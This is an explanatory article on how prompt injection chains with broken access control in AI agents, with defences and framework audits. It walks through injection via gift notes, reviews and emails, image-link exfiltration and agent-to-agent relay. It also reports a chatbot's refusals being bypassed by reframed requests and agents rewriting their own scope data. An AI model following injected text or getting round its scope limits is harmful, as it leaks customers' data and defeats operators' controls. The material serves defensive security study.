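# Broken access control combined with prompt injection in AI applications

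## What are broken access control and prompt injection?

Broken access control is a software flaw in which a missing or incorrect permission check lets someone read or change data they have no right to. Web developers have dealt with this flaw for decades. Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. An attacker can chain the two in AI agents, which are language models connected to software that carries out the actions they propose.

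### Authentication, authorization and the object-level check

Authentication establishes who is making a request, as a login page does with a password. Authorization decides whether that party may perform a particular action on a particular object. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate the two because they fail in different ways. A program can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for what it requests. The party whose rights count in the decision is called the principal, which may be a person, an organisation or a program.

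Suppose that an online shop has 10,000 customers, among them Ana and Ben. Ben signs in to the shop's website and opens the page for one of his own orders. His browser sends the request `GET /orders/5531`, together with a cookie that identifies his session. Ben then changes the last digit and asks for order 5532, which belongs to Ana. Authentication succeeds, since the cookie is genuine and the request really does come from Ben. The outcome now depends on how the application looks up the order:

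```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 5532
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 5532 AND customer_id = [signed-in customer]
```

The first query returns Ana's order to anyone who knows or guesses its number. The second returns nothing to Ben because the extra condition compares the order's owner with the signed-in user. This is an object-level check, which verifies that the requester may access the specific record requested. Security engineers call the absence of this check broken object-level authorization (BOLA). Auth0, a company that sells identity software, notes that the older name is insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

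Broken access control is the wider term and also covers, for example, an ordinary user who reaches functions meant for administrators. Many applications guard against that with roles, which group permissions under labels such as "customer" or "administrator". Roles don't help in Ana's case, because she and Ben are both customers, and customers may view orders. To tell a proper request from an improper one, the application has to check who owns the record.

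### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. An agent can affect the world because an application runs the model in a loop. The application first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, descriptions of the available tools, and any documents or earlier results that seem relevant. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a function name and argument values. The application executes the call with credentials it holds, appends the result to the context, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer for the user.

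The model produces a function name and a number, and ordinary software uses them to access the database, so the model never touches it directly. A developer can therefore place a check between the model's proposal and its execution. Surapani and colleagues use that moment as their unit of analysis. They define a tool invocation as any request made through a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. The definition covers a seemingly harmless lookup as well as a payment, because both need someone's permission.

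On an ordinary website, Ben's click produces Ben's request, and the server can tie the request to his session. In an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and earlier tool results come between the user's wish and the action, and the model generates the argument values. Surapani and colleagues conclude that someone must be able to establish whose authority a request uses and for what task, as well as which credential it carries.

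Agents of this kind are no longer rare. The same review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public Model Context Protocol (MCP) repositories. A growing share of those tools takes actions. MCP is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data through servers.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, defines prompt injection broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the definition covers any input, from a malicious or a legitimate user, that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The narrower sense, in which an attacker writes the text on purpose, is the one that matters for access control.

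In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions to the model, for instance in a chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, document or calendar invitation. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, introduced the indirect form and showed that an attacker without access to the chat can plant instructions in data that the application is likely to retrieve. The attacker can then reach another person's session, with that person's data and permissions. Email is an obvious channel because an email agent needs permission to read the inbox, and anyone who knows the address can send text to it.

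A model can follow injected instructions because the system prompt, the user's request and the retrieved material all reach it as one stream of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the root cause is that developers have no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

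Databases had a similar problem. Attackers used to type fragments of database commands into web forms, and careless applications pasted those fragments into their own commands. Programmers dealt with this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers put markers around the system prompt and the user's message, and they train models to give some parts of the context priority over others. But training only makes a model likely to follow those priorities, and it can fail on wording that nobody tried in training. Filtering out suspicious words is not a complete solution either, because an instruction can be phrased in any way and in any language. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) adds that OWASP's current definition of prompt injection includes instructions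 hidden in images or audio.

The OWASP project leads write in the new edition, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They advise assuming that injected instructions will sometimes get through, and limiting what the model can do and where its output can go. On that view, access control provides much of the protection, because an authorization check in ordinary code returns the same result however persuasive the injected text was.

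### The compiler and the billing file

Programs misused people's authority long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

The system had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Any user could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also set it up to collect statistics about the use of language features in a file called SYSX/STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records were also there, in a file called BILL.

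A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open the file for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler held the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing BILL by name would protect only one of several sensitive files, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when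 written but, in Hardy's analysis, became wrong when he and his colleagues granted the licence.

He attributed the fault to the compiler drawing its authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, with "no way to keep them apart". A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. Here, the user could not write to BILL directly but could make the compiler do so by supplying its name.

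A program has ambient authority when it can use a permission just by naming an object and an operation. The system grants or refuses the request based on a general property of the program, such as the account it runs under, because the name carries no permission. The program has no way to specify whom a request is for.

Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each request. With the user's authority selected, the attempt to open BILL would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy preferred a design based on capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, so a user without a capability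 for BILL could not make it the output file.

Complete mediation, another principle from classical security work, means checking every access at the point of use, so that a broad credential issued at the start of a session does not authorize every later action. Surapani and colleagues apply this principle to agents, saying that the application should check each tool call, however the agent obtained its credentials. Hardy's case shows why frequent checking is not enough. The operating system checked the compiler's request to open the file against the compiler's licence, when it should have checked whether the user had access.

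### Where OWASP places the two weaknesses

OWASP maintains separate ranked lists for web applications, applications built on language models, and agents. Broken access control ranks first on the web list. The current edition, for 2025, came out that November, according to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, also labels it A01.

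Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top 10 security risks for language-model applications. OWASP released this edition at the start of August 2026 and described it as the latest a month later (OWASP, 2026). Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system too much power to act, rose from sixth place to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* does not list broken access control by name among the ten categories. However, much of it falls under excessive agency, since OWASP counts excessive permissions among that risk's main causes, alongside excessive functionality and excessive autonomy.

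These ranks reflect practitioners' judgement more than how often incidents occur. In the 2026 edition, practitioners' votes made up 75 percent of the weighting, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents made up the rest. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams' efforts to block such attacks, which leave fewer successful ones to record in public databases. That may well be right, but public incident counts cannot confirm it because blocked attacks usually go unrecorded.

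The language-model list covers the model as a component inside an application. Once the model can call tools and its actions have consequences, OWASP refers readers to its list for agents, published on 9 December 2025 as the edition "for 2026" (OWASP, 2025). Both weaknesses appear near the top of that list under other names. The first entry is Agent Goal Hijack, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decisions. The second is Tool Misuse. The third, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak access they have inherited. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates it with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The categories overlap a good deal, and OWASP maps prompt injection to six of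 the ten.

### The shop's support assistant

Suppose now Ana and Ben's shop adds a support assistant to its website. The developers give the model two tools. The first, `get_orders(customer_id)`, returns the orders that a customer has placed or is due to receive, with addresses and any gift notes. The second, `refund(order_id, destination)`, refunds the price of an order to the given card or account. The application runs both tools with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Because any customer might ask for help, the developers let this account read the records of all 10,000 customers.

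Ana signs in and asks where her parcel is. The application puts her message and her customer number, 2041, into the model's context. The model generates the call `get_orders(customer_id=2041)`, the application executes it, and the model turns the result into a reply. The database request contains the service account's credential and the number 2041, but nothing that identifies Ana as the requester.

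Ben has a customer account like Ana's, number 7316. He knows nobody else's password and has no access to the shop's servers. He can reach the assistant directly, by typing whatever he likes into his own chat, or indirectly, by sending Ana a present with a gift note that `get_orders` will return the next time she asks about her deliveries. In Hardy's terms, the service account is the home files licence and a customer number is a file name.

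## How do the two weaknesses combine into one attack?

Each weakness can be present or absent, so the shop's support assistant gives four cases to compare. Where the shop enforces the object-level check, the application refuses a `get_orders` call if its customer number differs from that of the signed-in customer. The assistant can also read product reviews to answer questions about the goods, and anyone can post a review without an account.

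| Case | Object-level check | Injected text | What happens | What the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enforced | None | Ben asks about his own parcel | Nothing beyond Ben's own record |
| 2 | Enforced | In the gift note that Ben sends to Ana | The model follows the note during Ana's session | Ana's record, if a return path exists |
| 3 | Missing | None | Ben asks in plain words for customer 2041's orders | Any record, unless the model declines to fetch it |
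| 4 | Missing | In a product review | The model follows the review during some customer's session | Up to 10,000 records, if a return path exists; the attacker needs no account |

In case 2, Ana asks about her deliveries, and `get_orders(customer_id=2041)` returns Ben's gift note along with her orders. If the model follows the instructions in the note, its calls for other customers' records still fail, but a call for Ana's record succeeds because she is signed in. The answer appears on Ana's screen, so Ben needs a way to get it. If the chat window loads images from any web address, the model can write Ana's details into an image address on Ben's server, and her browser will send them there when it requests the image. If Ben had typed the same instructions into his own chat, the access check would have let him retrieve only his own record.

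In Case 3, Ben simply asks the model for customer 2041's orders, and nothing in the software stops him. The model may still refuse, either because the system prompt limits it to the signed-in customer or because it was trained to be cautious with such requests. If the system prompt sets that limit, Ben's message counts as direct prompt injection, because he has to get the model to disregard the developers' instructions. Without that limit, it isn't injection, because his request contradicts none of their instructions.

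In case 4, a stranger posts a review, and any customer who asks about the product brings the review into the model's context. The review can direct the model to call `get_orders` for one customer number after another. The figure of 10,000 is an upper limit, because each call returns one customer's record and most applications cap the number of calls in a session. But the stranger needs no account to reach those records, because the calls run in a customer's session with the shop's credential.

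The missing access check determines how much data an attacker can reach, from one customer's record to everything the service account can read. The injected text lets someone outside a session direct what happens in it, and can also get the model to carry out a request it would have refused if asked plainly.

### The permission condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this situation as a condition on a permission graph. The graph contains a set of sources, which include users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself, and a set R of permitted pairs. The pair (Ana, Ana's record) is in R because Ana may read her own record. The pair (Ben, Ana's record) is not. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

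```
(user, target) ∉ R    and    (agent, target) ∈ R
```

where ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". Siu and colleagues' example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no permission for the personnel database, but the agent has, for administrative work.

Ben's plain request meets the condition because he has no permission for Ana's record, while the assistant has permission for every record. The product review also meets it, since the customer who asked about the product has no right to the other 9,999 records. The gift note does not meet it because the user in that session is Ana, the target is her own record, and (Ana, Ana's record) is in R.

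The gift note fits the formula if we replace the user with the author of the text. Ben wrote the instruction, and (Ben, Ana's record) is not in R, but the assistant has permission to access the record. So under indirect injection, the relevant principal is whoever wrote the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C relays a similar design rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

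That rule is hard to apply. Ben has an account, so the shop could look up what he is allowed to do. But the shop can't identify who wrote an anonymous review, so the only safe assumption is that the writer has the rights of a visitor without an account. After reading the review, the assistant would then have to stop fetching orders, even for the customer who is waiting for an answer.

*Silent Egress* (2026) draws a related contrast between the older cases, where it was unclear which principal the program served, and agents that read web pages, where it is unclear what the principal intended. The shop's check correctly establishes that Ana is signed in, but it has no information about whether she wanted her address sent anywhere.

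### Four properties of a secure action

Permissions alone don't distinguish Ana's request from the instructions in Ben's note. Siu and colleagues therefore judge each action by four properties and count a failure of any one as a security violation.

| Property | What it requires | How the shop's assistant can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The user's goal is allowed, and the steps so far still serve it | Ben types instructions that override the developers' rules |
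| Action alignment | Each single action serves that goal | Ana asks about a parcel, and the model sends her address to a stranger |
| Source authorization | The instructions behind an action come from an authenticated source | The instruction came from a gift note or a review |
| Data isolation | Information moves only between sources that R permits | Ana's record reaches Ben |

No current system has all the information needed to check these properties. Siu and colleagues represent this information with "oracle functions", which by definition return the right answer. One identifies which inputs worked as instructions for a given action, another traces each input to its origin, and the rest determine whether the steps serve the user's goal. Real defences approximate these functions, for example by using a second model to check whether a tool call fits the request.

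Direct injection violates task alignment because the user's goal conflicts with the developer's. Indirect injection violates both source authorization and action alignment. Siu and colleagues require both violations because agents often have good reasons to follow outside instructions. For example, a cooking assistant should follow the oven temperature in an online recipe, even though the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source.

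The missing check is harder to classify. It lets Ben's request violate data isolation, since R contains no pair that would let Ana's record reach Ben. Siu and colleagues describe the confused deputy as a violation of source authorization, but their combined definition doesn't support that. Ben is signed in, so he is an authenticated source and his request meets the source authorization condition.

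The combined definition has a second difficulty. Stripped of its notation, it reads:

```
secure = task AND action
         AND (authenticated source OR action)
         AND isolation
```

Any action that passes the first line must satisfy action alignment, which also makes the bracket on the second line true, so the bracket can never change the result. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page names the payment card to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's goal, but the source condition in their formula lets it through. Only data isolation could still reject it, if R contains no pair linking the recipe site to the card. The shop has the same exposure when Ana asks for a refund and the gift note supplies the `destination`, because the refund serves her goal even though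 the money goes to Ben.

### Where authority comes from and where text comes from

Surapani and colleagues make the same distinction with two separate graphs. The principal and delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. At the shop, it runs from the customer and the shop's owners to the assistant and then to the tools. The information and provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. Ben's gift note enters this graph at the order database, passes through the result of `get_orders` into the model's context, and may end up in the arguments of a later call.

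A tool such as the order database appears in both graphs because the assistant needs permission to use it and because it contains text that strangers wrote. Permission to read the database only allows the assistant to fetch that text and does not entitle the people who wrote it to give the assistant instructions.

The two graphs show different faults. When Ben plainly asks for Ana's orders, the provenance graph shows no fault, because Ben typed the request in his own session. The delegation graph does show one, because nobody with a right to Ana's record passed that right to an assistant working for Ben. With the gift note, the delegation graph shows no fault, because Ana may read her record and the assistant works for her. Only the provenance graph shows that Ben's words prompted the action. The product review shows up as a fault in both graphs. Surapani and colleagues conclude that an authorization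 decision should use the two graphs together, with the delegation graph establishing what authority is available and the provenance graph establishing whether the content behind the action is entitled to use it.

### The attack in five steps

The attacker first has to place text where the application will load it during a session that has useful permissions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) lists the usual places: retrieved documents, web pages, emails, support tickets, product descriptions, earlier tool results, and messages handed over by another agent. The attacker controls content in each of these without touching the application's code. The shop could keep gift notes out of the session by having `get_orders` return dates and delivery status without them. It could keep reviews out of sessions that can access orders by having a separate assistant answer product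 questions. Both measures make the application somewhat less useful, and an email assistant could hardly work without reading email.

The model must then treat the text as an instruction. Defences at this step only make that less likely, and an attacker can usually try again. The stranger has to post the review only once, because each customer who asks about the product creates another attempt. If the model follows the review in 2 percent of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance that the attack works at least once across 100 customers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that a residual rate of a few percent may be tolerable for the quality of answers but not for irreversible actions.

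An injected instruction that the model accepts can cause harm only through a tool call, so the agent needs a suitable tool and the model must be able to fill in its arguments. An attacker who tampers with a web request has to know its format, but *Silent Egress* points out that one who injects text can describe the goal in ordinary language and let the model work out the function and its parameters. Developers can block the attack by removing the tool or by having the application set an argument itself, for instance by filling in the customer number from the session.

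*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) explains why forbidding every argument value that came from outside content would disable many legitimate tasks. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent learns the file's identifier only by searching. Using that identifier fills in a detail of a task the user authorized. If the same search result also asks for a copy to go to an outside address, following it would add a recipient the user never authorized. Both values come from the same untrusted text, so a rule based on origin alone would either allow both or block both.

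The application then has to execute the call without an adequate check. Mellafe Zuvic isolated this step in a small experiment. He built two payment tools with LangChain, a widely used framework for agents, on top of a mock merchant system. He used a fixed output instead of a live model. The output was a call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's account, and LangChain's normal procedure executed it. When he sent the same call through a check that compared the account with a list of verified ones, the check refused it before the tool ran. The experiment cannot show how often models produce such calls, because he wrote the output himself, but it does show that the same call can be harmless or costly depending on the code that receives it.

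Checking the format of the arguments can't replace the object-level check, because 2041 is a well-formed customer number whether Ana or Ben is signed in. In the gift-note attack, even the object-level check passes, since it compares Ana's number with Ana's session. Stopping the attack at this point requires a rule about the action itself, such as allowing refunds only to the card used to pay for the order.

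Finally, the attacker needs either a return path, meaning a way to receive the data, or a lasting effect. When Ben types into his own chat, he gets the data in the reply. When the application follows his text in Ana's session, the reply goes to Ana, and the data reaches him only through another channel, such as an outgoing email or a web request. Limiting the application to approved addresses closes most of those channels. An attack that changes a record needs no return path. For example, if Ben has a refund issued to his card, he gets the money once the bank processes it.

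Researchers differ on whether the attack has already succeeded before this last step. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* counts a success only when an unauthorized call produces a real external effect, so it excludes reads that cause none. This definition is sensible for measuring injection, but it misses some access control failures. If a product review makes the assistant show a customer other people's orders, the assistant has already disclosed them to someone with no right to see them, even if the reviewer receives nothing.

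The effects of an attack can outlast the session. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a malicious document and stores in its memory that a user named Alice has temporary administrator privileges for all databases. When Alice later makes a request, the agent retrieves the entry and treats her as an administrator. The false entry is dangerous only because this agent uses its memory to decide what users may do. If the database checked Alice's rights in the company's own permission records, the entry could still lead the model to propose a query she isn't allowed to run, but the database would reject it.

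### Two possible orders

In the attacks described so far, the attacker first injects text and then uses it to exploit a missing access check. An attacker can also start with the access flaw and use it to plant the text.

Suppose the shop's website lets each customer save delivery preferences, such as "leave parcels with the neighbour", and the application adds this note to the model's context whenever the customer opens a chat. The web page for editing the note lacks an object-level check. Ben changes the customer number in the request from 7316 to 2041, as he did earlier with an order number, and saves his own text as Ana's preferences. This step doesn't involve a language model. From then on, Ben's text enters every chat Ana starts, and the model receives it as something Ana wrote.

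Even a correct check on `get_orders` can give little protection. Ben can plant the same text in all 10,000 accounts. Each time one of those customers opens a chat, the assistant may fetch their own record, which the check permits, and send it out through any available return path. Ben has to collect the records one session at a time, but the missing check on writing still gives him much of the data he could have obtained through a missing check on reading.

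This order also gets past defences that rely on the origin of text. The shop's database lists the preferences under Ana's name, so a system that tracks sources would treat them as text from an authenticated customer. It would need a record of who made the edit to detect the problem. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a related safeguard within a single task, in which a value that first appeared in untrusted text stays labelled as untrusted whenever it reappears. This safeguard also misses Ben's edit, because he made it on the ordinary website before the task began.

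MITRE's *Chains and Composites*, part of its catalogue of software weaknesses, calls such a sequence a chain, in which a "primary" weakness creates the conditions for a "resultant" one. In Ben's second attack, the unprotected edit page is the primary weakness and the injection is the resultant one. The product review fits the definition less neatly, because the gap in `get_orders` was there from the start and the review supplies the request that exploits it.

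### Relay through several agents

In many systems, an agent called the orchestrator receives the user's request, splits it into parts, and passes them to sub-agents that have their own tools. The orchestrator can pass along injected text with those parts.

Surapani and colleagues describe one such attack. A user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize invoices from an inbox, which requires only read access. One of the emails contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment service executes the call. The service can verify the finance agent's identity, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email triggered the payment.

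Nobody gave the orchestrator permission to pay, and it may not even have a payment tool. The attacker's text still reached one because the orchestrator passed the request to the sub-agent without the limit on what the user had allowed. Checking the sub-agent's credential doesn't stop the payment, since the sub-agent is authorized to pay invoices. The payment service would need to know what the user had originally allowed. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires cryptographic evidence that links the authority used at every handover in a multi-agent system to a grant by a human. It also lists a compromised sub-agent with overly broad authority as a separate threat, because such an agent can do damage beyond its own task.

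Text can also pass from a sub-agent back to the orchestrator and on to the other agents. Surapani and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' demonstration of "prompt infection", in which an injected instruction copies itself from agent to agent like a computer worm. Authentication between the agents does not detect the attack because each message comes from a genuine agent.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only one agent acting for one user. When one agent hands a task to another, the framework doesn't specify which of the four properties the handover must satisfy and which apply to the work that follows.

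### Is injection a cause or only a route?

Different teams are usually responsible for the two weaknesses, so it matters which one is called the cause. Quarkslab, a security company, built a medical assistant with an unprotected lookup tool to show that the fault lies in the tool, and it describes injection as "just an attack vector, not the root cause". Mellafe Zuvic's analysis also supports this view, because a model that someone has tampered with before release could propose the same unauthorized call without any injected text. A check on the call would stop both attacks, so it is a better defense than guarding against injection alone.

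David C starts from the model's inability to separate instructions from data. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". In his view, the risk can be reduced but never removed, and an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should consider not using a model for that purpose. He mainly recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, rather than relying on better models. Quarkslab proposes a similar remedy.

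Surapani and colleagues hold that both weaknesses matter. They say that filtering malicious text without limiting authority addresses "the symptom", while limiting authority without tracking the influence of untrusted text addresses "only part of the cause". This wording gives authority slightly more weight by placing it closer to the root cause.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 200 papers, proposes that both weaknesses have a single root cause, which is that an agent's permissions stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. This explains the gift note well, because Ana's permissions are the same before and after the assistant reads Ben's words, but the assistant is no longer safe to trust with them. It explains Ben's plain request for Ana's orders less well, because nothing untrusted had entered the context and a fixed rule comparing two customer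 numbers would have stopped him.

MITRE's catalogue defines a composite as a vulnerability that exists only when several weaknesses are present together, so removing any one of them prevents it. The best-known example is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is signed in. One of the weaknesses this attack requires is a program that acts as an unintended go-between.

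By this test, the answer depends on the harm being explained. A stranger without an account needs both weaknesses to read thousands of customers' records through a product review, so both are causes of that attack. With the object-level check in place, the review could expose at most the record of the customer in that session. Without the injection, the stranger could not direct the assistant. Ben's plain request needs only the missing check, provided the model complies. The gift note works even with every object-level check in place. The description of injection as "only the vector" therefore fits Ben's request but not the gift note.

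Existing classifications also treat the two weaknesses separately. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's risks to MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. It matches prompt injection to several injection weaknesses, including one written for language models, and excessive agency to missing authorization and missing authentication. A tester who reports the injection and another who reports the missing check have each found a real flaw, in different parts of the code.

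Part of the disagreement is about what "authorization" covers. If it means only comparing the signed-in user's rights with the record, the gift-note attack involves no authorization failure, and injection has to be a separate cause. If it also covers whether the author of a text may direct the agent, the attack exposes a missing authorization check as well. The narrow meaning has the advantage that developers already know how to build the check, which can compare two customer numbers in a line of code. The broader meaning also requires deciding whose words prompted a tool call, which depends on the tracing that Siu and colleagues could describe only as an ideal function.

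## Where do authorization checks go missing?

A request from Ana passes through several pieces of software before it reaches her record. The application runs the model, a framework turns the model's output into a function call, a tool server may execute that call, and a database or search index returns the data. Developers could put an object-level check in any of these places, but the check often goes missing because the people who build one part expect another part to do it.

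### One account for every user

The shop's assistant reads every customer's record through one service account, so the database applies the same access rules whether Ana or Ben is asking. If the application doesn't compare customer numbers, the database won't stop Ana from reading Ben's record. The database log won't show which customer was behind each read either, because it records only the service account.

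An application with a shared account can still check authorization by comparing the numbers before it uses the account. The risk grows when the application passes the credential on. *Delegation Without Trust* models a main agent that receives one broad credential and hands it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. In each of 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 combinations of tool and resource in the test environment. This result follows from the simulation's design and doesn't measure real products, but it shows that the damage depends on what the credential gives access to, however small the sub-agent's task is.

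### Rules that exist only in the prompt

The system prompt may limit the assistant to the signed-in customer's orders. That instruction may make the model refuse when Ben directly asks for Ana's orders, but it can't stop a tool call that the model does produce. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises that authorization checks "must not be delegated to the LLM", through the system prompt or otherwise.

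*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested how well models follow such a rule. On 200 tasks, the models received tools from two domains, along with a system prompt that listed the tools they could use and forbade all others. No model complied every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule in 11.5 percent of cases, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, largely ignored it. When a proxy instead removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, the violation rate fell to zero for every model. Newer models may follow written lists more closely, but the proxy doesn't depend on the model's compliance, because a model can't select a tool that the application never offers.

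Removing tools would not protect Ana's orders, since she and Ben both need `get_orders`. The shop's rule is about which records each customer may see, and such rules quickly become complicated. For example, if Ben sends Ana a present, she may see the parcel but perhaps not its price or Ben's home address. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test by Sanyal and colleagues in which even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to follow several access rules that affected one another.

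### Identifiers from the model or the browser

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a publicly documented shop chatbot with almost the same fault as the invented one. The model extracted an order number from the customer's message and passed it to a lookup function, which fetched the order from the database without checking whether the person was signed in or owned the order. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and full delivery details. Order numbers were a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so there were at most a million to try, and the shop did not limit how many a person could request.

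The obvious repair is to compare the number with the user's rights before the lookup. That works for Ana, whose rights cover one customer record, but less well for people with wider rights. Suppose a customer-service employee who may open any customer's record asks the same assistant about Ana's parcel, and Ben's gift note makes the model request somebody else's orders as well. The application confirms that the employee may read that record and returns it.

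Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, analyse this problem for services with many tenants, meaning customer organisations whose data the service must keep apart. In the usual design, the caller names a tenant and the service checks that the caller has a right to it. This works for ordinary programs because their code determines which tenant they name. A model chooses the tenant from everything in its context, including text from strangers. If p is the user and Rows(t) is the data of tenant t, one successful injection can reach

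```
Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) over every tenant t that p may access
```

The check still limits the attacker to tenants the user may access, but not to the one the user is working on. This adds little risk for a user who manages one hotel, but a user who manages fifty could expose all of them through one poisoned document.

Baig and colleagues tested the design in 373 trials, with eight model configurations and two ways of connecting to the server. In 41 trials, the model had a plausible pretext for reading a tenant outside the current task, and the tool accepted a tenant number, which the server checked correctly. The model tried to read the other tenant's data in 26 of these trials, and the server returned it each time because the user had the right to access it.

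When Baig and colleagues removed the tenant number from the tool's arguments and took it from the user's verified credential instead, the model could no longer specify another tenant when calling the tool. But in 12 of 56 trials, the agent bypassed the restriction by rewriting the stored information that determined its scope. Removing the argument therefore works only if the agent can't alter the source of the number. The same condition applies if the shop fills in the customer number from Ana's session.

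The study also explains why developers miss some checks they know they need. If every tool has to add its own condition to every query, a service with 20 tools and 30 tables has up to 600 places where somebody can forget one. A query without its condition returns too many rows but no error message, so a developer who tests with a single tenant's data won't notice.

The identifier can also come from the user's own browser. In *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, Praetorian, a security testing company, describes examining a client's chatbot for signed-in users. The developers had added a filter that scanned messages for prompt injection and had instructed the model in the system prompt to protect sensitive information. But each request also contained a number called `account_id`, and the application did not check that it belonged to the sender.

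The testers tried the values from 1 to 57, sending the same message five times for each because a model's answers vary. They received summaries of other users' conversations, some with names. The chatbot refused direct requests for a conversation history but complied when the testers presented the request as an analysis of the user's past questions, so its refusals hid the missing authorization check without preventing access. Praetorian points out that testing only the model's resistance to injection would not have uncovered the flaw, because the testers had to change a number outside the message.

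The account is undated and comes from a vendor that doesn't name its client, so outsiders can't verify it. It still provides more evidence than a code review could, because the testers retrieved other people's data. As with the shop, the fix is to take the number from the signed-in session.

### Treating a tool's presence as permission

Capability gating controls which tools an agent can see, while per-call authorization checks whether the principal may make a particular call, with its specific values, at that moment. The shop has to give the assistant the `refund` tool for it to handle refunds, but per-call authorization is still needed to limit which orders it may refund and where the money may go.

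Mellafe Zuvic audited three widely used agent frameworks to find out whether they apply a deterministic, fail-closed authorization check to the argument values of a tool call after the model produces it and before it runs. A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same call in the same circumstances. A fail-closed check refuses the call if no rule covers it or if the check itself breaks down. He audited fixed versions of the public source code so that others can inspect the same lines.

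| Framework | Audited code | What it restricts by default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits 00ad96c and bdb323e | The tool must be registered, and its arguments usually need the right format | Whether the argument values are allowed |
| LlamaIndex | Version 0.14.23, commit 520aa4e | The tool must exist | Whether the argument values are allowed |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits 0b4961f and f54c9e6 | The developer's list of actions and the limits of the Stripe key | Whether this amount, customer or payment is allowed |

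All three provide capability gating, but none provides per-call authorization by default. LangChain looks up the function that the model named, checks the form of the arguments and runs the function. Developers can attach callbacks, which are their own code that runs at set moments, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop the call. They can also require a person to approve calls, but they have to add that step themselves.

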